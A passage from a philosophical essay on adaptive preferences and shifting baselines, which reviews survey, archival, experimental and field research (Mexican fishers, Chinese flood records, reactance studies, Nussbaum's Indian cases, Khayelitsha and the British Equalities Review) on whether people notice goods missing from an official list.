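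Younger people can also give different answers from older people without being mistaken. If a researcher asks how fishing has changed since respondents began work, someone who began forty years ago should report a bigger change than someone who began last spring. Whether novices are mistaken makes little difference to anyone waiting for respondents to signal that a list needs revising, since an accurate novice is no more likely than a mistaken one to mention that fish were once abundant.

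A more important limit is that shifting baselines concern what people believe to be normal, whereas adaptive preferences concern what they want. A young Mexican fisher who has never seen a big grouper would presumably be delighted to catch one. He is like a fox who wrongly believes the grapes are sour and would change his mind after tasting one. The boatbuilder's daughter, however, might see a boat being built and still feel nothing. So this research supports premise 4, that people have no other way to tell that a good is missing, at least as much as premise 3. It shows that the memory of a good can fail to pass from parents to children in the same village, even when the children would want the good if they knew of it.

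In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) surveyed 330 people online about ten British bird species and the need to conserve them. They compared the answers with long-term records of bird numbers. Older people's ideas of the past agreed better with the records. Older people were also more likely to see a greater need for conservation of three declining species, which is limited evidence that what people remember is linked to what they would ask of a government.

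### Forgetting within one lifetime

Research on shifting baselines distinguishes the two reasons the boatbuilder and her daughter would be silent. In generational amnesia, younger people never learn what older people experienced. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change come to believe that things were always as they are now. Papworth and colleagues drew this distinction in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009) and reported signs of both kinds in how people in Britain perceived changes in bird populations. They also argued that establishing a shifting baseline requires evidence that the environment itself changed. Without it, a researcher might attribute a difference between generations to younger people's ignorance when it came from older people's nostalgia.

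A committee has less time to learn about a lost good if personal amnesia is common as well as generational amnesia. If only generational amnesia occurs, the committee can ask anyone old enough to remember the good. Otherwise, many of those people will have forgotten it themselves. A difference between age groups' answers cannot show whether personal amnesia is also occurring, because it makes older people's answers more like younger people's. If older people have forgotten a great deal, a survey may find no gap between generations, which a careless reader will take as a sign that nothing has been lost.

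*Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) describes two other errors: failing to notice a change at all, and remembering one that never happened. Gao and colleagues studied Qunli New Town, a recently built part of the Chinese city of Harbin, where nature had declined and then partly recovered. According to official documents, the river there had 79 fish species in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. The researchers interviewed 42 residents, surveyed another 1,018 online and checked what people said against the measurements.

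Spending time outdoors usually did not improve people's understanding of the environment. People understood it better if they took an interest in local nature and stayed longer on each visit, while those who got their information from television and other media tended to have inaccurate perceptions. This suggests that mere exposure may not bring a forgotten good back to people's attention. If the imagined country reopened a boatyard and gave everyone an afternoon tour, most of them might learn nothing about boatbuilding.

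Harbin also shows that a recovery can look different depending on when a person first knew the river. A resident who arrived in 2000 and paid attention has seen the number of fish species nearly double and has good reason to be pleased, while one who remembers the 1970s knows that fifteen species are still missing. An administration that surveyed only newcomers would conclude that the recovery had been a success, and in a new town most residents are newcomers.

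### What written records preserve

Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that old records may not make up for people's short memories, because those who wrote them may have had short memories too. Their paper, *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia*, compares Chinese archives from the Yellow River basin with tree rings. The archives contain descriptions of floods and droughts by officials and local chroniclers between 1470 and 1900. Tree rings also reflect how wet each year was, but do not depend on anyone's judgment.

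Suppose a region gets 500 millimetres of rain one year. A chronicler whose adult life has averaged 650 will call it a drought, while one who has lived through thirty dry years may call it normal. If chroniclers judged by their own experience, their descriptions should match the tree rings better when each year is measured against the recent past than against all four centuries. Song and colleagues found that they did, and that the match was generally best when each year was compared with a period of 20 to 40 years, or about a generation. One writer reported in 1746 that a river had risen higher than in previous years, so later readers have to guess how high it was.

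The improvement was modest. The archives and the tree rings initially agreed at only 0.19, on a scale where 1 means that two series rank the years identically and 0 means that they are unrelated. Measuring against the recent past improved this by at most about 5% over the whole period, but by nearly 20% for an average stretch of two centuries. Tree rings are also an imperfect guide to rainfall. Song and colleagues added a simulation in which artificial chroniclers reproduced the pattern if they judged each year by their own lives, but not if they judged it by the whole archive. The pattern is therefore what one would expect if chroniclers relied on memory, although such a simple simulation cannot exclude other causes.

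If the finding holds up, it weakens one of the better replies to premise 4. According to that reply, the boatbuilder's grandchildren would learn about hard accomplishment from old memoirs. But writers rarely describe what they take for granted. A memoir from a country full of boatyards will mention the hull that split, because that was unusual, and may never mention that everyone the author knew had made something difficult.

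Records also have to reach the people who set the targets. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* gives the example of the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea that has changed enormously since the early nineteenth century. When the official British conservation committee set objectives for restoring it in 2012, it relied on data from the previous ten years, although historical records were available. This baseline left out two centuries of losses, so the committee did not consider bringing back the fish communities of the past.

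Professionals do not always make this mistake. A survey of British nature reserve managers about six species found that experience made no significant difference to what they thought the current, maximum or target numbers were. The researchers calculated that any effect too small for them to detect would hardly matter in practice. Reserve managers have training and regular bird counts, which may be why newcomers do not have to rely on what they saw when they were young.

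Ordinary conversation can also help people notice what has gone missing. *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome* (da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) examined what people in two rural communities in north-eastern Brazil knew about medicinal trees and shrubs. One community lived beside a badly damaged forest and the other beside a forest guarded by a sugar company. Beside the damaged forest, people of different ages had broadly similar perceptions of how the plants had changed, although the researchers had expected a wide gap between old and young. The networks through which people taught one another about the plants looked more resilient beside the guarded forest, where more plants remained to use in teaching.

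The two communities are a useful exception to the review of 73 studies, though they are too few to overturn it. Parents have a reason to show their children medicinal plants. People remember a good more easily if one person has to teach another to use it, and this would have been true of boatbuilding while people still needed boats.

### Goods that no question mentions

In their second round of interviews, da Silva and colleagues asked about the ten native woody plants that people had mentioned most often in the first. Limiting the list is a sensible way to keep an interview short, but it made the most forgotten plants the least likely to be included in the comparison. A plant that only two or three of the oldest residents remembered would not have been among the ten, so the researchers would not have asked whether it had become scarcer.

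Most surveys have a worse version of this problem, because the investigators write the questions before they meet anyone. The officials near Calcutta asked widows about their health because they already regarded health as a good. Burchardt could study satisfaction with income because the panel's designers thought money mattered. If the imagined country's administration ran an excellent survey on its five listed goods, it could discover that people were hiding an illness or had resigned themselves to a cold house, but it would learn nothing about accomplishment, however honestly people answered.

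Answers to a general question about satisfaction with life, which names no goods, could alert an official to a decline even while everything on the list improved, but they would not show what was missing. If the whole country lost the good at about the same time, there would be no unaffected group for comparison, and any gains in comfort might hide the loss. If the yards closed in some districts years before others, the official could compare the districts. That comparison would work only until people's satisfaction recovered, as it did among the widowed Germans, and it would never work for children who had grown up after the closure.

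Open-ended questions are more promising. The Mexican fishers named the vanished species themselves, so a researcher who had never heard of the Gulf grouper could have learned of it from them. The same method might reveal a good that no official had thought of, if some respondents remembered it. The committee could ask people of every age what they did in an ordinary week when they were twenty, and look for activities that only the old mentioned. This would work even if nobody were dissatisfied, because the boatbuilder could mention that she used to build boats while insisting that she was glad to have stopped.

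Many of the activities on such a list, like carrying water or washing sheets by hand, would not be worth keeping. Deciding which had been good for people would still require argument or a trial. The method also works only while people who did these activities are alive and remember them, so a committee that reviews its list every ten years would have perhaps four or five chances to use it after the last yard closed.

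## Experiments on unavailable and missing goods

Surveys compare people whose lives already differ in many ways, whereas an experimenter can decide at random who may have a good and then ask both groups how much they value it. If the people who cannot have it value it less, that is probably because it is unavailable to them. Psychologists have run such experiments since at least the 1960s, mostly on sour grapes, because participants arrive with wants that the experimenter can frustrate. Lifelong habituation is harder to produce in a laboratory, but research on how people overlook missing information comes close to it.

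### Outcomes that people cannot change

In the week before the American presidential election of November 2000, Kay, Jimenez and Jost surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University for *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002). The survey opened with a forecast, supposedly from experts with an excellent record. Depending on the version, it predicted a win for Al Gore by eight or four points, a tie, or a win for George W. Bush by four or eight points. Republicans rated each candidate's presidency as more desirable the more likely it seemed. Democrats did the same less strongly, and the effect on their ratings of Bush fell just short of statistical significance. People who supported neither party showed no such tendency.

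Some respondents may have been following other voters, whose views they could infer from a forecast of votes. So for their second study, Kay and colleagues chose a decision that officials would make. They told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a very large or a small rise or fall in tuition fees. The likelier a very large change seemed, the better students thought of it, whether it was a rise or a fall. The likelihood of a small change did not affect their opinion of it.

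Students still rated any fall in fees far above any rise. Their opinions moved towards what they expected but did not reverse, so they would still have told a committee that they wanted lower fees if asked. Because each student read only one version, the study compared groups and did not observe anyone changing their mind.

Earlier attempts had given mixed results. In 1991, McGuire and McGuire found no sign that people adjusted their opinions of events, such as higher ticket prices for major sports, to how likely those events were. In a 1982 lottery experiment, Pyszczynski found that people with a poor chance of winning thought less of the prize, but only if it was large. Kay and colleagues conclude that people adjust only when they care about the outcome. This explanation fits all the results, but they devised it partly to account for the failures to find the effect. Independent preregistered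 replications, in which researchers commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before collecting data, are hard to find.

People also seem to grow fonder of an outcome when they know they cannot reverse it. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, gave Harvard students a free photography course. Each student printed two of their photographs and then gave one up. The experimenter told some students that they could swap the prints during the next few days, and told the others that the print they gave up would be sent to England at once. A few days later, the students who could not swap preferred the print they had kept by a wider margin than the students who could. The difference remained on about the eleventh day, when nobody could swap any more. Another group, who only predicted how they would feel, expected that being able to swap would make no difference.

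The students knew the rule before they chose, so those with only one chance may simply have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert removed this problem in a second study, in which 60 students ranked nine art posters and could take home either their third or their fourth favourite. After choosing, they learned whether they could exchange it within a month. Half the students again only made predictions. Among the rest, those with a final choice ranked their poster about 0.7 of a place higher within fifteen minutes, while those who could exchange it hardly changed its rank. The groups had only 14 and 15 people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. When the researchers described both versions to other students, most preferred the one that let them change their minds.

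If the finding is right, a boatbuilder should become content sooner if the administration closes her yard permanently than if it closes it for a trial period. A trial closure would leave her less happy but better able to report what she lost, since she would keep comparing it with what she has. Even so, she might not ask for the yard back, since only one of the photography students who could exchange their prints wanted to do so.

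### Whether the want has gone

Kay and colleagues asked people how desirable an outcome would be but never gave it to them, so their results leave open whether people had stopped wanting it or had only come to expect less from it. *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Pedersen, 2020) reports six experiments with 1,304 people in which Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent separated the two possibilities.

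In the basic design, people took a practice round of a cognitive test and received made-up results. The researchers told half of them that they had scored in the bottom 20% and the other half that they had scored in the top 20%. Everyone then predicted, on a scale from zero to ten, how happy they would be with a score in the top 10% on the real test. Those who believed they had done badly predicted less happiness. The researchers then told everyone that they had achieved a top score. The two groups were equally happy, and the people who had been given low practice scores were much happier than they had predicted.

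This effect has a better replication record than most findings in this research. It appeared in Norway and the United States, in laboratory, field and online settings, and in two preregistered replications. The main exceptions were people with a strong desire to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them.

These participants resemble the fox who is wrong about the grapes, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to correct a list by letting people try things. But the experimenter gave the participants their success, and in ordinary life they would have had to try again first. Sjåstad makes this point in Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, warning that people who underestimate a reward may not fully commit to pursuing it.

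He favours self-protection as the explanation. People with poor practice results also said that the test had little to do with who they were or with their future, until they received a top score. A related Chinese study supports this explanation. In *How Current Failures Affect Evaluations of Future Goals*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked 350 people, in what they called a fun quiz, to guess the weight of things like whales and aeroplanes and the number of leaves or students in a picture. People who were told they had done well at one task and badly at the other expected more happiness from later success at the one they had failed. In a second experiment, with 407 people, failure made success seem less attractive when the test threatened people's self-esteem, and partly had the opposite effect when little was at stake.

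This matters for the boatbuilder because the closing of her yard did not reflect on her skill. She has less reason to protect her pride by disparaging boats than someone who gave up opera because she couldn't sing well enough. But self-protection cannot fully explain such changes in attitude, since the Stanford students had not failed at anything and still became less opposed to higher fees.

### When a restriction raises desire

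Elster acknowledged that people may want a thing more because they cannot have it. Psychologists call a closely related response reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that somebody has restricted or threatened. In an early experiment by Jack Brehm and others, people choosing a record as a gift rated one of the records as much more desirable after learning that it was no longer available.

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, tried to explain why research on reactance seemed to contradict research on sour grapes. They noticed that people in reactance experiments could usually get the thing another way, such as by buying the record in a shop. They proposed that people accept a restriction that is complete, certain and permanent, but resist one they might still avoid.

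To test this, they told 76 students that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who thought the law was certain liked lower limits more, and students who thought it was only likely liked them less, though the second difference was just short of statistical significance. Frequent drivers accounted for both effects.

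A second study asked 258 Americans how much they cared about being able to use a phone while driving. Those who read about a ban in the United States cared less than those who read about the same ban in India if the ban was certain to take effect, but more if it was only probable. Bans in India made no clear difference. This counts against the idea that a definite ban merely convinces people that using a phone while driving is dangerous, because a definite ban in India should have been just as convincing.

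Laurin and colleagues suggest that people might reject even a certain restriction if it were too abhorrent, such as a sudden announcement that the state would arrange all marriages. Their results also do not fit easily with the study of tuition fees. By their rule, an 80% chance of a large rise should have provoked resistance because the rise was not certain, yet Stanford students viewed a rise more positively at 80% than at 20%. The difference may be that higher fees feel like a cost, whereas a speed limit or a phone ban stops people from doing something they are used to doing, but neither study tests this.

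Officials can also find reactance hard to interpret. In *Vaccination policy reactance*, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021) used surveys and two preregistered experiments, with 4,629 people in Germany and the United States, to study reactions to compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. They found that reactance to a mandate could make people less willing to get a flu vaccine or follow other protective measures. An official who saw only a drop in flu vaccinations might conclude that people no longer cared about flu.

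In the imagined country, the boatbuilder's desire is likely to be strongest while the closure is still under discussion, when she has something to lose and some hope of keeping it. Reactance does little to strengthen her daughter's desire, because no one has threatened a freedom the daughter has. It also does little to strengthen desire for goods that disappear gradually and without announcement.

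Learning that the arrangement could change might help people after a loss. Laurin and colleagues speculate that citizens may accept a regime for as long as it seems permanent, and become angry when they hear that similar regimes have fallen. A visitor who described how her own country had reopened its boatyards might have a similar effect on the boatbuilder. The boatbuilder already knows about boats, but she would learn that she had given up hope too soon.

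### Before and after a change takes effect

People seem to find a change more acceptable once it takes effect, even if they knew it was coming. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, studied three changes: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, restrictions on smoking in Ontario and the inauguration of Donald Trump. People viewed each change more favorably in the days after it took effect than in the days before. Laurin preregistered one of the three studies.

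In San Francisco, Laurin surveyed only 29 residents the day before the ban and 50 during the following week, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. With so few people, a difference in who answered could have affected the result. Similar results across three such different changes are more convincing than any one of the surveys.

A larger investigation had similar results. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, analysed existing surveys of 49,674 people and ran six preregistered experiments with 4,629 more. The surveys covered smoking bans in European workplaces, seatbelt laws in the United States and stricter speed limits in the Netherlands (Technical University of Munich, *Why people reject new rules*, 2025). People objected more to such measures before they came into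 force than afterwards.

In those surveys, people may have learned from experience, like a smoker who finds that he enjoys eating in a smoke-free canteen. The experiments exclude this kind of learning. Researchers described measures such as a speed limit or a tax on meat to people in Britain and Germany. They told half that the measure was about to start and half that it had been in place for a year. Nobody had lived under the measure as described, but people who imagined it as established objected less than those who imagined it as about to start.

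The reason seems to be that before a change, people think about what they personally will lose, and afterwards they think more about what society gains. Telling people about the social benefits in advance reduced their initial resistance. This shift in attention makes it easier to introduce good policies, but harder to find goods missing from a list. People notice benefits such as better health, which are likely to be on the list already because they were the reason for the policy, and they stop thinking about personal losses that nobody listed.

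The experiments do not show how a want fades over a year, because participants only imagined the year. They do suggest that before a committee changes anything, it should ask people what they expect to lose and write down the answers. Asking them to remember later would be less reliable. PsyPost's *Voters rewrite past election predictions to protect their political identities* describes a survey in which Trump's supporters, after he won, remembered predicting a fairer election than they had predicted days earlier.

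### Goods that nobody thinks of

The daughter has no earlier preference to adjust and no loss to stop thinking about. Experiments on omission neglect, the tendency to overlook missing information, are more relevant to her because participants don't need to have given anything up.

In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003), 171 students read four comments about a bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame and styling, and others about its components, warranty, weight and ride. The researchers then removed the description and asked which features matter most in judging any bicycle. On average, students named 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four they had not. Whether the comments praised or criticized the bicycle made no clear difference. Students who knew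 a lot about bicycles were much less affected by which features they had read about, but there were only 18 of them.

Another experiment asked 98 business students to divide 100 points of importance among the features of a car. One group's list had nine features and the other's had three, and both ended with a category for all other attributes. Students with the long list gave the three shared features 34.7 points and everything else 65.3. Students with the short list should therefore have put about 65 points in the final category, but they put only 19.2 there. Leaving six features off the list reduced the weight given to unlisted features by about 70%, even though the form reminded students that other features existed.

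A committee that publishes five goods and adds a box marked "anything else?" relies on a similar category. If citizens behave like these students, they will treat the five goods as most of what matters and leave the box nearly empty. The students with the short list also thought more highly of the car and were more likely to think they had enough information to judge it. People who judge their country by a short list may likewise think too highly of it and see less need to look for other goods.

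Sanbonmatsu and colleagues describe a 1978 study in which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people why cars fail to start. When the researchers removed three of six causes from a list, people mostly reassigned those causes' share of the failures to the remaining three instead of to "all other problems". In a 1992 study, people with little or moderate knowledge of cameras judged a camera about as favourably and confidently from a few good features as from many.

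Students may have reasonably assumed that whoever wrote the description had picked the most important features. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, because knowledgeable students presumably made the same assumption and were less affected. Whether it does hardly matters for a public list, because citizens will also assume that officials had reasons for choosing those five goods, and will underrate the missing ones either way.

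Seeing a second option can correct the error. In a third experiment, 83 students read about a car with three good features, either alone or beside a second car described by six other features. Students who saw only the first car named its three features as important more often than the other six (1.53 against 0.88, adjusted for there being twice as many of the others). Without being told that the first car's description was incomplete, students who saw both cars named the two sets about equally often (1.30 and 1.31) and rated the first car lower than those who saw it alone.

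The way a question is framed may also affect whether people notice missing goods. *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* reports that people notice omissions more readily when they are judging something near and when they are thinking concretely. Asking what makes a good society is distant and abstract, so a committee might learn more by asking citizens to plan next Tuesday for a particular fourteen-year-old.

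These results explain how the boatbuilder's daughter could fail to mention accomplishment without ever having suppressed a wish for it. She judges her life by the goods around her, as the students judged the bicycle by the features in front of them, and she has never acquired the knowledge that protected the experts from doing the same. Premise 3 of the argument about incomplete lists, that people who live without a good may never learn to feel the lack of it, therefore does not depend on sour grapes.

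But the students could recognize a missing feature as soon as they saw it. They already knew that cars should be reliable and only needed a reminder. The daughter might see people building boats abroad and still not care, so a comparison may not be enough for her.

None of these experiments tests whether people would come to want an unfamiliar good, because participants could always name what was at stake: a president, a fee, a photograph, a test score or a reliable car. The laboratory effects also appeared within minutes or days, and even a study lasting several months would be short compared with a childhood. Researchers cannot raise children without a particular good to see whether they miss it.

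Researchers could run a smaller experiment instead, using an unfamiliar craft or game. One group would learn a version that lacked a rewarding feature from the start, another would lose the feature halfway through, and a third would keep it throughout. The researchers would ask everyone an open question about what could be better, and only then let them all use the full version for a few weeks. If the first group never mentioned the feature but did not want to give it up after using it, the feature would be a small example of an unlisted good that people would not have asked for but could come to want.

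## Field reports and public list-making

Outside the laboratory, people who have lived for years without a good sometimes start to ask for it. Field reports describe several such cases, mostly among poor women. Some researchers and governments have also invited people to help write a list of goods. These reports cannot separate causes as an experiment can, because several things usually changed at once. But they concern things that matter a great deal to the people involved, and they give some idea of whether discussion alone has ever been enough to make people ask for a missing good.

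### Three cases from India

The women in Andhra Pradesh who did not regard themselves as malnourished lived near the town of Mahbubnagar. The government programme in their village aimed to make women more aware of their situation. Nussbaum reports that it left them much less content, so it would count as a failure if judged by satisfaction. The women protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a visiting health worker.

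The organizers presumably told the women something about health, but they also gave them an occasion to meet and showed them that somebody in the government was interested. Any of these might have started the protests. Discussion certainly played a part, but the women were talking with people who already knew what was missing. The government had recognized health as a good before it sent the organizers to raise awareness of it.

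Vasanti, whose story Nussbaum tells in *Feminism and International Development*, had thought of her husband's violence as part of a woman's lot, but she seems to have left him before she joined any discussion group. He gambled and drank, and when the household money ran out, he had a vasectomy to collect a cash payment from the local government. This left Vasanti without children to help her. When she could no longer live with him, she went back to her own family. She slept on the floor of her brothers' shop and earned a little by making eyeholes for sari tops on her father's old machine. Her brothers found her a lawyer and lent her money for a better machine.

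She didn't like depending on them, so she paid them back with a loan from the bank of the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), a women's organization with more than 50,000 members. When Nussbaum met her, she was earning 500 rupees a month, had two savings accounts and wanted to do more in SEWA's union. She had also made friends with Kokila, an older, lower-caste potter who helped the police identify cases of domestic violence.

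Vasanti found people to talk to, including a friend who did not accept that women had to put up with violence. But she left because the abuse was painful, and she could leave because her brothers, whom Nussbaum calls unusually helpful, had a shop and some money to spare. People who lack a good missing from the list may not feel this kind of pain, and then nothing prompts them to look for a way out.

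Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for about forty-five years, and the silence lasted throughout her working life there. She moved 500 to 700 bricks a day on her head, twenty at a time, and never earned more than five rupees a day. Men did the same work for a while and then moved to moulding bricks or loading the kiln, which was lighter and paid up to twice as much. Women never had the chance to learn those jobs. The law classed the kiln as a cottage industry, so no union protected its workers.

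### Silence as prudence

Nussbaum's accounts of Jayamma do not quite agree. In her article on adaptive preferences, Nussbaum writes that Jayamma neither protested against the kiln's rules nor thought them wrong, because that was how things were. In *Feminism and International Development*, she writes that Jayamma feels she has "a bad deal" but sees no way of changing it. A woman who thinks this still wants something better, though she may see no point in mentioning it.

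Other details fit the second account better. Jayamma refused to become a servant, explaining that "your alliance is with a class that is your enemy". She applied for a widow's pension, but the village office turned her down because she had able-bodied sons, although they refused to support her. Her granddaughter has a nursing diploma but would have to pay 2,500 rupees, or 500 days of Jayamma's best wages, up front for a chance at a hospital job. Jayamma keeps the diploma in a box and shows it sadly to visitors. But she spent more on educating her sons than her daughters, even though daughters in Kerala often support their mothers, so some of her own choices followed custom.

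The economist Bina Agarwal defends the prudential reading for rural women in South Asia more generally. In a 1997 article on bargaining within households, she argues that women who comply in public may do so because they have nowhere else to go, and that their private actions show this. Some secretly sell a little of the household's grain or leave savings with a neighbour. A woman who hides money from her husband knows that her interests differ from his. Agarwal's view is close to James Scott's view of slaves and serfs.

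The philosopher Uma Narayan discusses women in a Sufi Muslim community in Delhi who wear the veil. They find it uncomfortable and know that seclusion deprives them of education and freedom of movement, but they also value the standing the veil gives them and know what they would suffer if they stopped wearing it. Narayan thinks they are bargaining with the options they have. She also told Nussbaum that in her mother's generation, upper-caste women who had to take paid work tried to hide it from their relatives, so an investigator who asked those relatives would have concluded that such women never worked.

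If this reading is generally right, finding out what a list leaves out is easier than the adaptation argument suggests, because people still want the missing goods and need only a safe way to say so. A researcher could test this by making it safer to speak while telling people nothing new, such as by replacing a public meeting with private interviews. If complaints then appeared, people had been holding them back. The programme near Mahbubnagar doesn't provide this test because it probably gave the women both information and protection.

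Even so, prudence is a less natural explanation there than at the kiln. People who hope for help have a reason to exaggerate their hunger, and these women apparently did not know that they were malnourished. The evidence that they were content earlier is imperfect, though, because Nussbaum talked to them after the programme had arrived. They may have remembered themselves as more resigned than they had been, especially if the organizers had taught them to see their past that way.

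Agarwal, Scott and Narayan all write about people who could see others enjoying what they lacked and who had reason to fear asking for it. Neither is true of the boatbuilder's daughter in the imagined country.

### Preferences that run one way

Critics might say that the programme near Mahbubnagar replaced one set of habits with another. Nussbaum replies that once people have had a central capability, they do not want to lose it. Vasanti fits this pattern. She could have gone on living on her brothers' money, but after earning some of her own, she took on a debt to become independent of them.

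Nussbaum accepts that an educated woman may return to a traditional life. She distinguishes choosing that life from wanting to remove the alternative, and thinks few women who have had all the central capabilities would deny them to other women. The right question for a former boatbuilder is therefore whether she would close the yards to everyone, since she may be tired of boats but still want her daughter to have the choice.

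The claim is plausible for literacy or freedom from violence, but it is hard to use as a general test of what belongs on a list. The test requires people who have had the good. If everyone has lost it, nobody can say whether they would give it up. If some people have it, those who tried it and disliked it may have left. For example, researchers who interviewed women in a city about the freedom they found there would miss those who hated the city and went home.

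If von Weizsäcker is right that people generally come to value whatever situation they are in, habit will also make almost any change they welcome look one-way. The boatbuilder doesn't want to return to her yard, so the test could count her leisure as a central good just as easily as it counts Vasanti's income.

A fairer test would follow people who moved in both directions. Suppose that a hundred people leave boatyards for a life of leisure and another hundred do the reverse. If ninety in each group want to stay where they are after five years, habit is enough to explain it. If ninety of those who took up boatbuilding want to stay but only forty of those who gave it up are content, habit cannot explain the difference, and boatbuilding probably offers something that leisure doesn't. (The groups would also have to be similar to begin with, or the result might only reflect who chose to move.)

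Goods that take long training to enjoy could fail even this test. Suppose learning the violin is mostly unpleasant for the first 500 hours and rewarding after that. A three-month trial at five hours a week gives a beginner about 65 hours, and most people would gladly give up the violin at that point. Reading also takes a long time to learn, but seeing what their neighbours get out of it gives learners a reason to keep going. Once nobody plays the violin well, a beginner can only take someone's word that the first 500 hours are worth it.

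### Talking it through in Khayelitsha

Khader's book on adaptive preferences gives development workers a discussion-based method. As Robeyns describes it in the chapter that LibreTexts reprints, a worker who suspects that a group's preferences are adaptive first talks with its members to understand how those preferences affect their basic flourishing. If the suspicion still seems justified, the worker and the group look together for a way to change things. The people affected by the change therefore help decide what was wrong.

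Khader warns that workers can make other mistakes besides misreading another culture. They may attribute someone's behavior to her psychology when an outside constraint explains it, for example by thinking that Jayamma carried bricks because she lacked ambition. They may also overlook a trade-off, in which someone gives up one good to protect another.

*Aspirations and human development interventions* (Conradie and Robeyns, 2013) describes a project in a similar spirit that Ina Conradie ran between 2005 and 2010 in Khayelitsha, a township of Cape Town. She asked women to imagine a birthday many years ahead, at the end of a good life, and to say what they had achieved. The women then spent one day a week for eight weeks discussing, among other things, how race, class, gender and culture restricted them. Four successful businesswomen from Khayelitsha helped to lead the groups. The women then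 had to choose an aspiration and act on it, with some money and training to help.

At first, some of the women said they wanted a child, a wedding or a university education, and others said they wanted to leave the area or put up a tombstone for a dead relative. Once they had to act, they all chose to earn money together, by sewing, catering, nursing people at home or doing hair. Of the 25 women whose progress Conradie reviewed in 2010, 23 had shown some initiative in pursuing what they wanted.

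Conradie and Robeyns found no sign that the women's aspirations had adapted to their circumstances, and suggest that the discussion and the need to act may have prevented this adaptation. They acknowledge that the project cannot show what would have happened without it. The women were also not typical residents, since they had volunteered and local civic leaders had picked them partly for being active in the community. About half of those picked dropped out when it became clear how much time the project would take. Most of the women came from families that had farmed productive land a generation or two earlier, which may have made a different life easier to imagine.

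The project also shows how discussion can narrow what people ask for. The women dropped the tombstone and the university degree when they had to settle on something achievable. Putting income first was sensible for women who often could not feed their households. But most list-makers already know that poor women want jobs, so one who recorded only the final choices would have learned little.

Conradie and Robeyns compared what the women said with Nussbaum's ten headings and found that nothing fell outside them. Yet the tombstone fits under affiliation with other people only if affiliation extends to the dead. When Conradie raised the heading about other species and the natural world, the women laughed. To them livestock was wealth, food and a source of sacrifices for communicating with their ancestors. Conradie and Robeyns reasonably refuse to treat the laughter as a sign of adaptation. But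 someone looking for omissions might have asked whether staying loyal to the dead was a good missing from the list.

They also point out that people asked about their hopes seldom mention what they already have securely, so a community with good houses may not mention housing. People may also leave out goods that nobody has ever had. A list-maker can't tell from silence alone whether everyone has a good or nobody has ever had it, although only the second case suggests that something is missing.

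### A public list in Britain

The Khayelitsha project was small, but the British government tried something similar for a whole country. The Equalities Review, an inquiry that the Prime Minister set up, wanted a list of freedoms for measuring inequality. Vizard and Burchardt report in *Developing a capability list* (2007) that the Review recommended that all public bodies use the resulting framework to set targets and judge progress, much as the imagined administration uses its five goods.

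Burchardt and Vizard (2007), in *Definition of equality and framework for measurement*, describe how they took a core list from international human rights agreements and then asked the public to add to it and refine it. At each event, participants first said what a person needs to flourish, without seeing any list. The organizers then showed them the official list and asked for comments. This order was a good choice because people who see a list first tend to think mainly of what is on it.

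In the first round, 99 people took part. Much of what they proposed was already on the list, but they added creativity and intellectual fulfilment to a mostly practical heading on education. They also wanted the list to recognize doing things with other people, personal development, self-esteem and being able to hope for the future. Ordinary people made these substantial additions in response to a general question. But they already knew these goods from their own lives, and were telling lawyers and academics about goods that were underrated in the documents.

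Participants could add items but could not remove any from the core. When they showed little support for the right to form and join a trade union, Burchardt and Vizard kept it, reasoning that a short exercise with a small group should not overturn what the international community had agreed was important. Burchardt and Vizard (2009), in *Developing an equality measurement framework*, report that in the next round, elderly people and carers in Newcastle named trade union membership without prompting. If the first group had been able to delete this right, the list would have lost a freedom that others valued.

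Like Nussbaum's filter, the rule protects only goods already on the list. It can also make the list grow without limit. In the second round, a group of Bangladeshi men thought creativity was less valuable than the other items under education, but it was already on the list.

That round brought in 103 more people, from groups that the first had missed. Ten of them were Pakistani women in Leicester who spoke little English and held their discussion in Urdu. When asked what makes a good life, they named safe streets, clean surroundings, health care, education, decent jobs and police who come when called, much as other groups did. They talked about problems at home only after they had seen the official list. They wanted more control over their own spending, a home without violence, and husbands who shared and valued the housework. They did not want to have to ask their husbands or in-laws for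 permission for everything.

Burchardt and Vizard think the list may have prompted this because it stresses each person's freedom. The women may not have thought of their homes as something a public list could cover. Or they may already have had these complaints and taken the list as permission to voice them, as Agarwal and Narayan would expect. Either way, three hours of discussion and a written list brought out wants that a general question had not. But freedom from domestic violence was already on the official list. A list with only five goods, none of them about independence, might have prompted the women to say more about safe streets.

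The organizers had asked the women to concentrate on the parts of the list about family life, work and self-respect, and the Bangladeshi men to concentrate on others, such as health and education. The men may therefore have had things to say about their homes that they didn't raise. The organizers also gave participants the sections they had not discussed and offered a small payment for written comments, but only three people replied.

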